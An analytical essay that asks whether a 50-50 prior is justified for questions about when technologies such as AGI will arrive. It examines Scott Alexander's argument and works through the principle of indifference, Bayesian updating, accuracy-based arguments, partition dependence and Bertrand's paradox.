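# Is 50-50 a justified default for uncertain technological timelines?

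## The argument and the three technologies

The 50-50 default is the rule that a yes-or-no question about which one knows nothing starts at a probability of one half. Textbooks usually apply it to coins and urns. Forecasters encounter it when they face a deadline question, "Will this technology exist by year T?", about something nobody has ever built. They have little past data to count, because a technology arrives for the first time once or never, but they still need a starting point if they want to give a probability.

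In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2021) was inclined to start from even odds for artificial intelligence, though in the same paragraph he called 50-50 "the stupidest possible prior". He refused to give even odds to faster-than-light travel by 2100 or to slower starships. The passage is short and half joking, but it is specific enough to analyze.

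### Souf's question and Alexander's answer

The dispute began when the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the *Washington Post* about the harm that existing AI does, above all to employment. Alexander thought Acemoglu was dismissing the long-term risk from superintelligent machines, and attacked the article in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021). The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) released a reading of that post on 29 July 2021. Alexander then answered some of the readers who disagreed with him in a further post, probably in the first days of August, since it mentions a DeepMind paper on game-playing agents that had come out the week before.

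One of those readers, under the name Souf, wanted a convincing argument that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) is possible within a reasonable time, "like... 50 years". Souf would not accept the intuitions of eminent AI researchers as that argument. Souf also asked why the estimate should be some tens of percent and not "millionths of a percent". Taken literally, a millionth of a percent is one chance in a hundred million. Souf said that AGI was an extraordinary claim and ought to have extraordinary support.

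Alexander first pointed to AI Impacts, a research group that estimates how capable computers were in successive decades and extrapolates the trend to the year they reach human level, usually around the middle of this century. He granted that "capable" is very hard to define and that none of this would satisfy a jury, so he said his real answer was the prior. Souf had no conclusive evidence that AGI is impossible, and Alexander had none that it is certain, so he reasoned that it might or might not happen. He thought it would be odd for a fast-moving technology with billions of dollars behind it to reach some point and stop.

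He then turned to the three technologies. He rejected even odds for faster-than-light travel because it seems physically impossible, and for slower starships because space travel is not advancing fast and hardly anyone is working on it. He could think of no such reason to move away from 50-50 for AI. If he did move, he would consult trend lines like those from AI Impacts, expert opinion and prediction markets (where people bet on future events). All of these raised his estimate, so he did not think he would go below 50-50. He ended by conceding that there was a great deal of Knightian uncertainty, which those who use the term believe nobody can express as a known probability.

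Souf asked about the fifty years from 2021, which end in 2071, but Alexander answered for 2100. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, a 50% chance by 2100 would mean about a 36% chance by 2071. That is still tens of percent, so the different date doesn't weaken his case against a millionth of a percent, but his answer gives Souf no estimate for 2071. Alexander also didn't say what would count as AGI, though he came closest in a remark about AIs that feel "human level".

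Souf objected that talk of rapid progress assumes all progress in AI leads to AGI, which looked like sleight of hand. Alexander replied with a theory of intelligence. He argued that human brains resemble rat brains but are much bigger, so a basic working brain seems to become a human one by growing. Current AI systems, as he understood them, also had a general capacity for learning that engineers apply to a problem and supply with data, and this method had recently produced essays, music and pictures. He said people were still better at drawing training data from the world around them and learning from few examples, and they also had a system of motivation and attention that he found very confusing. He thought that system was the most likely to require a real break with existing methods, and he conceded that progress might stall there. This second answer does not depend on ignorance, so if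 the theory is right, it supports a high probability without relying on the 50-50 default.

### Updating in odds

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A prior is the credence that the person holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. What the evidence does to the prior depends on the Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* to 1 − *p*, so one half is 1:1 and 80% is 4:1. Then:

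new odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Suppose a forecaster starts with 1:1 odds on AGI by 2100 and then sees a trend line that reaches human level around 2050. She judges that researchers would have a 60% chance of finding such a line if AGI will arrive by 2100 and a 15% chance if it won't. The Bayes factor is 60/15, or 4, so her new odds are 4:1 and her new credence is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. The 60% and 15% are invented for this example. Alexander gave no such numbers, only a direction, but to "update up" from one half implies a Bayes factor greater than 1.

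The same evidence has very different results for people who begin elsewhere:

| Starting credence | After a Bayes factor of 4 | After a Bayes factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 31% | 99% |
| 1% | 4% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 million | 4 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

Anyone who starts with a probability of a millionth of a percent needs evidence with a Bayes factor of about a hundred million to reach even odds. Line graphs and surveys are much weaker evidence than that. Souf and Alexander could therefore have agreed about every graph and survey and still reached probabilities that differed by a factor of thousands, so he was right to say that his real answer lay in the prior.

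The evidence he lists is easy to double-count. Bayes factors can be multiplied only when each piece of evidence adds information that the others do not already contain. If trend lines, expert opinion and prediction markets each had a factor of 4 and were independent in this sense, their combined factor would be 64, which would raise a credence of 50% to about 98%. But experts look at trend lines, and people who bet on AI read the experts. If the surveys and markets only reflect the trend lines, the combined factor is still 4 and the credence is 80%. An expert's estimate of 70% also already includes the expert's own prior, so we cannot simply treat it as raw data.

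### What the contrast does for the argument

If the default applies to all three technologies before anyone looks at the evidence, each starts at odds of 1:1, and Alexander's remarks are informal Bayes factors. The apparent impossibility of faster-than-light travel is a factor close to zero. A factor of 1/999, for example, would lower its probability from 50% to 0.1%. Slow progress and a lack of effort count less heavily against starships, and a factor of 1/9 would leave them at 10%. Alexander gave no figure for either technology and said only that he would not want to put them at 50%.

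Alexander refuses to give even odds in some cases, so the contrast answers the weak objection that anyone who uses the default must give even odds to everything. In the comments, one reader recalled an elderly coworker who did that, reasoning that the answer to any such question is either yes or no.

They also show how little evidence it takes to move the estimate away from 50-50. Two offhand observations were enough for starships. Similar observations about AI point the other way: progress is quick, and many clever people with a lot of money are working on it. Alexander mentioned these facts a few lines before he gave 50-50 odds, so his estimate for AI did not come from complete ignorance.

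Those facts could be evidence that raises AI above one half from the same starting point as the starships, or they could be the reason AI qualifies for the 50-50 default in the first place. They cannot be both, because the trend lines that later "update up" the estimate measure the same progress. A forecaster who gives AI the default because of its speed and then raises the estimate because of its speed has counted it twice. Alexander did not say which he meant. Treating the facts as evidence is cleaner, and it makes the default less important than his wording suggests.

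Another reader disputed the premise that it would be odd for AI progress to stop, arguing that most technologies go through a long wait, a burst of growth and then a levelling off. Aviation went from the Wright brothers to the jumbo jet in about sixty years, and improvements since then have mostly been in fuel efficiency. Nobody in 2021 could tell whether AI would level off above or below human ability. In Bayesian terms, the objection is that rapid progress is nearly as likely if AI stalls short of human level as if it does not. The Bayes factor is then close to 1, so the forecaster makes little upward adjustment and her estimate depends even more on the prior.

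Alexander's argument also depends on which technologies he compares with AI. A reader calling himself Dionysus had imagined an engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who sees gunpowder improving and warns of weapons that can destroy a city. The engineer is eventually right, but his warning is of no use for five centuries. Alexander complained that such comparisons amount to choosing a case where worry was sensible or one where it was not. The same complaint applies to his own comparisons, because AI is bound to look promising beside a drive that seems to break the laws of physics and a starship that almost nobody is trying to build. Fusion power would have been a harder comparison, since governments have paid able people to work on it for decades and it still does not supply a grid.

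### A belief, a starting point or a rebuttal

"For AI, 50-50" can mean several things, and a defence of one of them may be useless for another.

The 50-50 figure can be the forecaster's considered view once all the evidence is in. A commenter read it this way and complained that Alexander still had no idea after years of writing about AI. The text doesn't support this reading, because Alexander said that the evidence moved him up and that he would not go below 50%, so his considered view was some unstated figure of 50% or more. A person who has studied a question and found strong evidence on both sides may well end at 50%, but she will defend that number by pointing to the evidence, since she can't plead ignorance.

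50-50 can be read as a starting point to adjust, and this reading fits his words best. Anyone who reads it this way has to explain why 50% is a better starting point than 10%, or than a spread of probability over possible arrival dates. How much the choice matters depends on the strength of the later evidence. With a Bayes factor of 1,000, people who start at 1% and 50% end at 91% and 99.9%, which is close enough for many purposes. With a factor of 4, they end at 4% and 80%. The starting point therefore matters most when evidence is weak, which is also when people feel they need a default.

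Alternatively, the argument can be read as a rebuttal of people who start near zero. This fits the exchange, since Souf's alternative was a millionth of a percent, and Souf held that the burden of proof lay on whoever thinks AGI likely. Alexander's point, made as a joke, was that near-certainty that something will not happen is also a strong claim and also needs support. That is a good reply, but it does not require a prior of 50%. A prior of 5% would have answered Souf just as well, and it might even have been enough to justify studying the risk. A reader called DYoshida complained in the same post that believers in near-term AGI, when pressed, fall back on saying that even a small probability makes the risk worth studying.

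The rebuttal also has no force against someone who gives reasons for a figure near zero, whether or not those reasons are good. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) sees "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years, citing among other reasons the claim that around three quarters of AI experts do not expect AGI to come from scaling up large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. The deadline is so short that someone could accept this conclusion and still give even odds for 2100. It is less clear whether the rebuttal applies to a commenter under Alexander's post, who put the prior for superintelligence barely above zero because intelligence took some four billion years to evolve and nobody really knows how it works. Another forecaster would start from one half and then count those facts as evidence. The line between prior and evidence is partly a matter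 of convention, and two people who draw it differently can seem to disagree about the default when they really disagree about how relevant the history of life is to computers.

None of this justifies the step from "it might happen and it might not" to a probability of one half. The lack of a conclusive argument on either side rules out credences of exactly 0 and exactly 1, but it is compatible with 1% and with 99%. Choosing one half requires the further premise that there is equal reason to believe either answer.

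## Why ignorance between two answers gives one half

The idea that equal ignorance implies equal probability goes back at least to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2008) quotes Laplace's 1825 definition of probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all "equally possible cases". Laplace counted cases as equally possible when we are equally uncertain of their existence. A yes-or-no question has two cases, so if we are equally uncertain of both, the probability of "yes" is one half. Later writers reached the same number by other arguments, one of which rests on caution about error rather than on evidence.

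### The principle of indifference

In 1921 John Maynard Keynes gave Laplace's idea its present name, the principle of indifference. As he stated it, if we know no reason to favour one of several alternatives over the others, then relative to that knowledge they are equally probable. Exactly one answer to a yes-or-no question is true, so the credences in "yes" and "no" add up to 1. If they are also equal, each is one half.

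The first line treats belief as a probability, and the second treats "yes" and "no" as the right alternatives to compare. Neither assumption follows from ignorance alone. Keynes stated the rule to criticize it, and warned that this simple form leads to contradictions. George Boole, the nineteenth-century logician, had already denied that one half expresses ignorance. He thought complete ignorance of an event should be written as 0/0, which has no definite value.

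James Hawthorne, Jürgen Landes, Christian Wallmann and Jon Williamson have tried to derive the principle of indifference from the much less controversial Principal Principle, the rule that someone who knows the objective chance of an event should adopt that chance as her credence. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) rejects their derivation. If this reply is right, the principle of indifference needs a separate argument.

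### Swapping a claim with its negation

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander returned to the default in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead and that we should go ahead with it. Alexander wrote that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. He added that anyone who offers another number has to make a specific case for it and can't appeal to uncertainty alone.

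Alexander seems to have made up the words for that post. A reader of the forum LessWrong who linked to the post also mentioned a long follow-up for paying subscribers, in which Alexander insists that 50% is right. Keynes wrote that the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons used the same device in *The Principles of Science* (1874), where he gave a probability of one half to the statement "A Platythliptic Coefficient is positive" on the grounds that nobody could reasonably give any other.

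One argument for one half relies on the symmetry between a sentence of nonsense words and its negation. Suppose a reader gives credence *p* to "bloxors are greeblic". She then learns that her dictionary had swapped two entries, so "greeblic" means what she would have called "not greeblic". She knew nothing that distinguished the two meanings, so she has no reason to change her credence in the sentence, and it stays at *p*. But the sentence now means what its negation used to mean, and she gave that 1 − *p*. Therefore *p* = 1 − *p*, and *p* is one half.

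The physicist Edwin Jaynes applied this reasoning to any number of outcomes. If swapping the labels of any two outcomes leaves our state of knowledge unchanged, all the outcomes must be equally probable, so each of *n* outcomes has probability 1/*n*. The Nuclear TALENT course notes *Indifferences and translation groups* apply this argument to a die, which requires that we have no information that breaks the symmetry, such as knowing that the die is loaded.

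Norton regards this as a more secure argument than plain indifference, provided that the two descriptions really are mirror images. Any feature of one description then also appears in the other, so it cannot be a reason to treat them differently. But the argument no longer works if even a single piece of information bears on only one side.

### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also promoted a more general method, which uses the entropy that Claude Shannon introduced into communication theory as a measure of uncertainty. The forecaster considers every probability distribution that fits what she knows and chooses the one with the greatest entropy, because any other would contain information she doesn't have. If *p* is the credence in "yes", the entropy is

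H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

The slope of this curve is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*). It is positive when *p* is below one half, zero at one half and negative above it, so the entropy has a single peak at *p* = 1/2. The entropy there is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (one bit). It falls to 0.325 at a credence of 10% and 0.056 at 1%. By this measure, someone who gives a technology a 1% chance without evidence is claiming to know a great deal.

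The derivation is correct, but it adds little support to the principle of indifference. The entropy formula gives the same result when *p* and 1 − *p* are swapped, so it treats the two answers alike from the start. Because its curve is symmetric and has a single peak, the peak must be at one half. The method also gives an odd result when a forecaster is sure that the probability is no more than 20% but knows nothing else. Entropy rises all the way from 0 to 20%, so she must choose exactly 20%, the highest number she has not ruled out, though many people in her position would choose something lower.

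### The smallest worst case

Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecaster's credence in "yes" and the truth, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. A forecaster with credence *p* scores (1 − *p*)² if the answer is yes and *p*² if it is no, and lower is better. The logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, is minus the logarithm of the credence the forecaster gave to the true answer.

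| Credence in arrival | Brier score if it arrives | Brier score if it doesn't | Worst logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, the worst possible Brier score is the larger of *p*² and (1 − *p*)². Unless *p* is 1/2, either *p* or 1 − *p* is greater than 1/2, so the worst case exceeds 0.25. At *p* = 1/2 it is exactly 0.25. The worst case under the logarithmic score is also smallest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals ln 2. A forecaster who wants to keep the worst possible score as low as possible should therefore say 50%.

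Richard Pettigrew's *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference* (2016) uses this kind of reasoning, which he calls the Argument from Accuracy, to defend indifference in general. We want our credences to be close to the truth. Pettigrew argues that before we have any evidence, we should be extremely cautious and choose the credences whose worst possible inaccuracy is smallest. Those credences divide belief equally over all the possibilities, however many there are, so with two possibilities each gets one half.

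His argument needs a rule of choice called maximin, under which each option is judged only by its worst outcome. *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017), a commentary on Pettigrew's work, singles out this dependence because he relies on other rules of choice elsewhere in the same book. Maximin does badly on average if the worst case is rare. Suppose that one in ten of the technologies people ask about arrives by its deadline. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. One who always says 10% scores 0.81 on the single arrival and 0.01 on each of the nine failures, for an average of 0.09. Her worst score is worse, but her average is much better. The cautious forecaster can rightly answer that she didn't know the frequency was one in ten, but then her 50% is a protection against her own ignorance and not an estimate of how likely the technology is.

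The result also depends on treating both kinds of error as equally bad, a judgment that has nothing to do with evidence about the technology. If a forecaster thinks it *k* times as bad to overestimate the probability as to underestimate it, her worst case is the larger of *kp*² and (1 − *p*)², which is smallest when the two are equal, at *p* = 1/(1 + √*k*). Her credence is then one third if *k* = 4 and one quarter if *k* = 9. Someone who fears complacency about AI more than false alarms would set *k* below 1 and end above one half.

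The philosopher Wayne Myrvold raised a different objection in *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017), that Pettigrew's indifferent credences make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose a forecaster faces ten similar deadline questions and has no evidence about any of them. There are 1,024 possible lists of yes-or-no answers, and she gives each list the same credence, so "yes" gets one half on each question. She then watches the first nine technologies fail to arrive. Two lists remain possible, one with "yes" in tenth place and one with "no", and she still finds them equally credible. She therefore gives the tenth technology 50%, as she would have done if the first nine had all arrived.

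She could avoid this by being indifferent over the number of arrivals instead, giving equal credence to each possibility from none to ten. After nine failures, she would then give the tenth technology about 9%. Both priors start each question at one half, so the 50-50 default doesn't determine which she should use, but only this one lets her learn from the record. Myrvold also examined a second rule of Pettigrew's, a weighted mean of the worst and best cases, and found that it allows some learning, though not the sort one would expect.

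In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), Pettigrew still permits the uniform prior, along with the scepticism about induction that comes with it, but he no longer says that rationality requires it. On this later view, a person may start at one half, but others may presumably start elsewhere, so his work now gives much less support to one half as a default.

### Whether anyone is that ignorant

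Each of these arguments is strongest for a question like the one about bloxors, but hardly any question people care about resembles it. Keynes saw the difficulty in Jevons's example and asked whether every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true for people who know no Arabic. He thought it useless for someone to discuss the probability of a statement she attaches no meaning to, because she has no proposition in mind to be more or less sure of. If she does attach a meaning to it, what she understands may already be evidence.

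Keynes suspected that this had happened to Jevons. "Positive" is a familiar word, and we know that it covers about half of the numbers. Keynes asked whether Jevons would also have given one half to the statement that a Platythliptic Coefficient is a perfect cube. Few people would, because perfect cubes are rare, even though they know no more about the coefficient than before. The same problem may affect the question of whether bloxors are greeblic. "Greeblic" looks like an adjective, and most adjectives are false of most things, so a careful reader might go a little below 50%. On the other hand, people seldom ask whether a thing has a property unless there is some prospect that it does. The two answers are therefore not quite symmetric, but nobody could say with much confidence which is more likely.

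Alexander does the same when he understands the words. In the post about bloxors, he says that if there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he suspects it doesn't, because most things don't. He has never heard of the drug, but he knows what drugs and cancer are, so his estimate that it works is far below one half.

The question "Will human-level AI exist by 2100?" is more like the one about the drug. Anyone who understands it knows that human-level AI would be a specific, new achievement, that people are trying to build it, and roughly how many years they have. Some of these facts count against its arrival by 2100 and some count for it. They might balance, but the forecaster can only find out by weighing them.

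Gallow (2022), in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, distinguishes two principles. The stronger one requires a person without evidence to give equal credence to every possibility she recognizes. The weaker one, which he attributes to Keynes among others, requires equal credence only when her evidence bears on the claims symmetrically, and having no evidence does not guarantee that. The weaker principle is hard to dispute, but it can't serve as a default because a forecaster must establish the symmetry before using it. So the 50-50 default needs the stronger one. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, makes a similar complaint about traditional indifference principles. He thinks it takes intellectual work to reach a position where we can treat a claim as a measurable risk, and that indifference principles make reaching it trivial.

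A forecaster can still keep the default if she starts at one half and treats everything she understands about the question as evidence, including what the question's words mean. But she then has to estimate a Bayes factor for the fact that the question concerns a novel and difficult achievement, and she has no better basis for that estimate than she had for choosing a prior.

### Norton's objection

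Norton accepts the swapping argument and concludes that ignorance is not a probability. He imagines a coded message about two matters, land and sea, and two code books for reading it. Each book gives a number to all sixteen statements that one can build from "land" and "sea", including one that is always true and one that is always false. A number that stands for a statement in the first book stands for its negation in the second. Someone who is completely ignorant about land and sea discovers that she has been using the wrong book. She has no reason to change her degree of belief in whatever a given number stands for, unless it stands for the always-true or always-false statement. She must therefore believe each of the other fourteen statements exactly as much as its negation.

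If degrees of belief are probabilities, each of those statements gets one half, including "land and sea" and "land without sea". "Land" is true in just these two cases, which can't both hold, so its probability should be the sum of their probabilities, which is 1. But "land" is also one of those statements, so its probability should be one half.

Norton thinks the swapping argument is sound, although most people would take this result as proof that it isn't. He says the argument rests on little more than the platitude that beliefs need reasons, and that the mistake is to require that probabilities represent ignorance. He proposes that a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every claim that could be either true or false, and that this degree is not a number and doesn't add the way probabilities do.

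The objection behind the formal result also applies to ordinary forecasts. A lack of evidence for a claim is not evidence for its negation, but when we use probabilities, we have to write as if it were. Suppose ten laboratories are trying to build a device, and we know only that exactly one will be first. Indifference gives each laboratory a 10% chance, and so a 90% chance of not being first. We become fairly confident that any given laboratory will not be first, without having any evidence against it.

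A defender of probability can reply that we did learn that the laboratory has nine rivals, and that this is a good reason to bet against it, since we know nothing worse about any of them. This reply is convincing for the laboratories. It is weaker for a single deadline question, where we have no list of rivals and must decide for ourselves what the alternatives to the technology's arrival are.

The other reply is that a forecaster who has to decide how much to spend on a risk can't multiply the damage by "ignorance" or apply a Bayes factor to it. Keynes also believed that some probabilities have no numerical value. In a review of his work, the philosopher Frank Ramsey (1922) compared him to a surveyor who gives a mountain a non-numerical height because mist hides whether it is taller than the others. The comparison works if there is a correct probability that we can't see. If a credence only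 describes the state of the person who holds it, there may be no such probability, and Norton can say that he is describing the forecaster's state accurately, but he doesn't give her a way to act on it.

Jaynes, on the opposite side, came to largely agree with Norton about complete ignorance. Norton reports that in 1973 Jaynes admitted that some problems leave so much unspecified that no distribution can respect all the symmetries, and that he called it a major weakness of statistics that nobody could tell in general which problems were well posed. In his last book, published in 2003, Jaynes wrote that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to yield a definite prior. Norton considers this a circular excuse for a method that has failed. Still, both hold that a probability requires some knowledge, which counts against a default that is supposed to require none.

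### Leong's objection

In *On Having No Clue*, Chris Leong reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. If we have two options, A and B, and no clue which is true, 50-50 looks neutral because a 60-40 split seems to favour one of them. But A may divide into two options about which we are equally clueless, and the same reasoning then gives each of the three a third. Leong says we need a reason to prefer the division into two. The natural reason would be that the two parts are equally likely, but that is what we set out to show. He does not conclude that 50-50 is wrong, but he wants people who use it to admit that they are making a judgment.

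Alexander makes nearly the same point against other people. In the bloxors post, he considers the argument that human extinction is only one of a hundred things AI might lead to, so its probability is about 1%. He dismisses this argument because it assumes that the hundred scenarios are equally specific and equally likely. But he makes the same assumption about two answers when he gives each a probability of one half.

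One of several replies from Leong's readers appealed to simplicity. If two hypotheses are about equally complex, we have some basis for giving them similar priors, and the options we get by dividing A are usually more complex than A. Leong thought this was a good point. It helps with rival theories, such as two explanations of the same observation. It helps less with a deadline question, because a simple sentence like "no human-level AI by 2100" covers outcomes as different as a permanent technical barrier, a war, a worldwide ban and an arrival in 2101.

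Another reader argued that there was no contradiction, because learning that A comes in two varieties gives us new information, which may change the probabilities. If we know that a screen shows one of three videos, a third each is reasonable. If we know that someone tosses a coin and tosses it again only after heads, then tails on the first toss gets one half and the other two sequences get a quarter each. Leong answered that it isn't clear which description is the baseline. The reader's examples support Leong, because in each of them we know how the outcomes come about and can use that knowledge to divide the probability.

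A third reply was that a truly clueless person could not divide the question at all. The reader who made it imagined facing an advanced question about a passage in a language he could not read. This is a good defence of 50% for bloxors, but it doesn't work for the cases that matter here, since anyone who understands "AGI by 2100" can quickly divide it.

Several readers were bothered that a coin flip and the question about bloxors both start at 50%. They would be astonished if a friend claimed to know how a fair coin was about to land, but they would happily believe a friend who claimed to know about bloxors. One of them suggested representing the difference with beta distributions, which describe both a person's probability and how firmly they hold it. One real observation in favour moves someone whose 50% has the weight of two imaginary observations to 67%, but barely moves someone whose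 50% has the weight of two thousand. This explains how a forecaster can say 50% about AI and still be easy to persuade, but it assumes the 50% without justifying it.

Keynes had tried to find the clue that Leong says is missing. He proposed that the principle of indifference applies only to alternatives that we cannot divide further into possible alternatives of the same form. "This book is red" and "this book is not red" fail this test because "not red" includes black and blue. Keynes concluded that his rule excludes every case in which the alternatives are a proposition and its negation. A deadline question is such a case. Arrival by 2100 can be divided into arrival in each of the decades before 2100, and failure to arrive by then includes arrival in any later decade.

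## How the wording and the deadline change the answer

Suppose a forecaster in 2021 uses the 50-50 default to estimate the chance that human-level AI will arrive by 2050, and then the chance that it will arrive by 2100. Both estimates are one half. The chance of arrival by 2100 is the chance of arrival by 2050 plus the chance of first arrival between 2051 and 2100, so she must give those later fifty years a chance of zero. She can't justify ruling them out if, as she claims, she knows nothing about AI.

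Any two deadlines create the same problem. If Alexander had also given one half to Souf's deadline of 2071, he would have ruled out arrival between 2072 and 2100. Someone who gives one half to arrival by next week and one half to arrival by the year 3000 has to believe that AI will arrive either by next week or after the year 3000. A forecaster can safely use the default for only one deadline, and the default offers no basis for choosing which one.

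### Dividing up the dates

She might try to avoid this problem by returning to even odds at each deadline. She gives AI an even chance of arriving by 2050 and, if it hasn't, an even chance of arriving in the next fifty years. That makes 75% by 2100. But if she returns to even odds every decade from 2021, there are eight decades through 2100, and the probability that AI arrives by then is 1 − (1/2)⁸, or 99.6%.

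Another possibility is to ask when AI will arrive and to treat the answers equally. There are eight decades from 2021 to 2100, and "later or never" makes a ninth case. With equal shares, each case gets 1/9 and arrival by 2100 gets 8/9. Other partitions (divisions of the possibilities into cases of which exactly one is true) give other answers:

| Cases that get equal shares | Number of cases | Probability of arrival by 2100 |
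|---|---|---|
| By 2100; later or never | 2 | 50% |
| Each decade to 2100; later or never | 9 | 89% |
| Each year to 2100; later or never | 81 | 99% |
| Each decade to 2200; later or never | 19 | 42% |
| Each century to 3000; later or never | 11 | 9% |

Nothing in the table depends on a fact about AI. The nine cases favor "yes" because "yes" is split into eight decades while "no" is left whole, but grouping those eight decades into one case, as the two-case partition does, is also a choice. The forecaster can't make the split fair by dividing "no" into decades too, because the decades after 2100 have no end, and infinitely many cases can't have equal positive shares that add up to 1.

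A prior over arrival dates removes the contradiction because the probabilities for all deadlines then come from a single distribution. That distribution may put the probability of arrival by 2100 at one half, but someone has to justify the distribution.

### Combinations of technologies

The 50-50 default can contradict itself even when the deadline is fixed. Consider three claims about 2100: there will be AI and starships, AI without starships, or starships without AI. Each can be posed as a yes-or-no question, so the default gives each a probability of 1/2, for a total of 1.5. But no two of the claims can be true together, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1. Norton's example of land and sea has the same structure.

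We can avoid the contradiction by using the default only for simple claims and calculating the probabilities of combinations from them. If AI and starships each get one half and neither affects the other, then AI alone, starships alone, both, and neither each get one quarter. The chance of at least one is then three quarters. For ten such technologies, the chance that at least one arrives is 1,023 in 1,024, but someone who applied the default directly to the question "Will any of these ten exist by 2100?" would have said one half.

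If the forecaster assigns a probability of one half to AI, to starships and to "at least one of the two", then the probability of both is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2, which is also one half. She must therefore believe that neither can arrive without the other, even though she hasn't looked at any history of technology.

Forecasters may also find it hard to say which claims are simple. Alexander's own account of intelligence includes a general capacity for learning and a separate system of motivation and attention. If AGI needs both, and each has an independent even chance of being achieved by 2100, AGI gets 25%. But there may be several routes to AGI, such as enlarging present systems, copying the brain in detail, or something nobody has thought of. If any one of these three would be enough, and each has an independent even chance, AGI gets 87.5%. The estimate falls when the forecaster splits the technology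 into necessary parts and rises when they split it into alternative routes, even though they have learned nothing new.

### Chords and cubes

Mathematicians knew of this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1889. It involves an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is drawn at random, what is the chance that it is longer than a side of the triangle?

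If one end of the chord is fixed at a corner of the triangle and the other end is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, the answer is 1/3. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is long enough only if it ends on the arc opposite that corner. If we instead choose a radius, pick a random point on it and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2, because the point has to fall on the inner half of the radius. If we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the disc, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall inside a concentric circle with half the radius and therefore a quarter of the area.

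The philosopher Bas van Fraassen offered a simpler case in 1989. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres, and we know nothing else about them. If all lengths are equally likely, half of the cubes have sides of 1 metre or less. Those same cubes have volumes of 1 cubic metre or less, and the volumes range from 0 to 8, so if all volumes are equally likely, they make up only 1/8 of the total. *Typical Worlds* (2019) retells this example but mistakenly gives 1/4 for the volume, which is the answer for the area of a face. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's conclusion that the partition we find natural often depends only on what we happen to be interested in.

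A deadline question can have the same structure. Suppose a technology needs 100 units of progress, and a forecaster knows only that the field makes between 1 and 5 units a year. The wait is therefore between 20 and 100 years, and the field must make at least 2 units a year to finish within 50. The forecaster can get two different probabilities of meeting that deadline from the same information. If she treats all rates of progress as equally likely, the probability is 75%, because three quarters of the possible rates are fast enough. If she treats all waits as equally likely, it is 37.5%, because only 30 of the 80 years in the range fall before the deadline.

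The standard mathematics of probability doesn't settle such cases. *The Principles of Probability* (2025), which builds probability from formal logic, points out that measure theory, the basis of modern probability, has no rigorous version of the principle of indifference. Measure theory therefore can't separate the principle's valid uses from its invalid ones. The book gives its own version within inductive logic, with Bertrand's chord as the last example.

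### Looking for the right partition

The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested that we should spread our belief evenly over the possible values of whichever quantity explains the other. In the example of the 100 units, the pace of research explains the length of the wait, not the other way around, so the forecaster should spread her belief evenly over the possible paces and answer 75%.

This rule is sensible when we know what explains what, but for AI we know that only in part. The pace of research depends on money, the number of able people and the difficulty of the remaining problems, and each of these has its own causes. Indifference about the difficulty of the problems will generally give a different answer from indifference about the pace. The rule also does not support the 50-50 default. Whether AI exists by 2100 is a consequence of when it arrives, which is a consequence of the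 research, so the rule would apply indifference to something earlier in that chain, not to "yes" and "no". Huemer's repair may well save the principle of indifference, but it does so by giving up the yes-or-no partition that produced the one half.

Naming a partition in advance isn't enough either. The philosopher David Builes defended a principle of indifference for a person who is unsure which of several similar observers she is, partly on the grounds that the principle specifies its own partition and so escapes Bertrand's problem. *Against Self-Location* (2024) replies that this is a virtue only if we have a reason to think that the specified partition is the uniquely rational one. A deadline question also specifies a partition, but only because whoever wrote it picked a year.

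For chords, a more practical solution is to ask how someone draws them. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) argues that the problem has a unique answer once we state it unambiguously and apply indifference at the level where the randomness enters. A person who spins a pointer to choose the ends of a chord will get different frequencies from one who throws darts at the disc to choose midpoints. This seems right, but it replaces ignorance with knowledge of a mechanism. A forecaster doing the same for AI would have to know what makes it arrive early or late, and then she wouldn't need a default.

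### Jaynes's invariance requirements

Jaynes hoped to get a unique answer without knowing how the chord is chosen. Bertrand's question doesn't specify the size of the circle, where it lies or which way it is turned. Jaynes therefore required that the answer stay the same when we enlarge, move or rotate the circle, and he concluded that only 1/2 meets all three conditions.

Many people accepted this as a proof, but Drory (2015) argues in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* that it isn't one. He says the same symmetries lead to all three classical answers, and to others, depending on how we assume the chord is selected. If he is right, Jaynes had already assumed a selection method, which the symmetries were supposed to determine.

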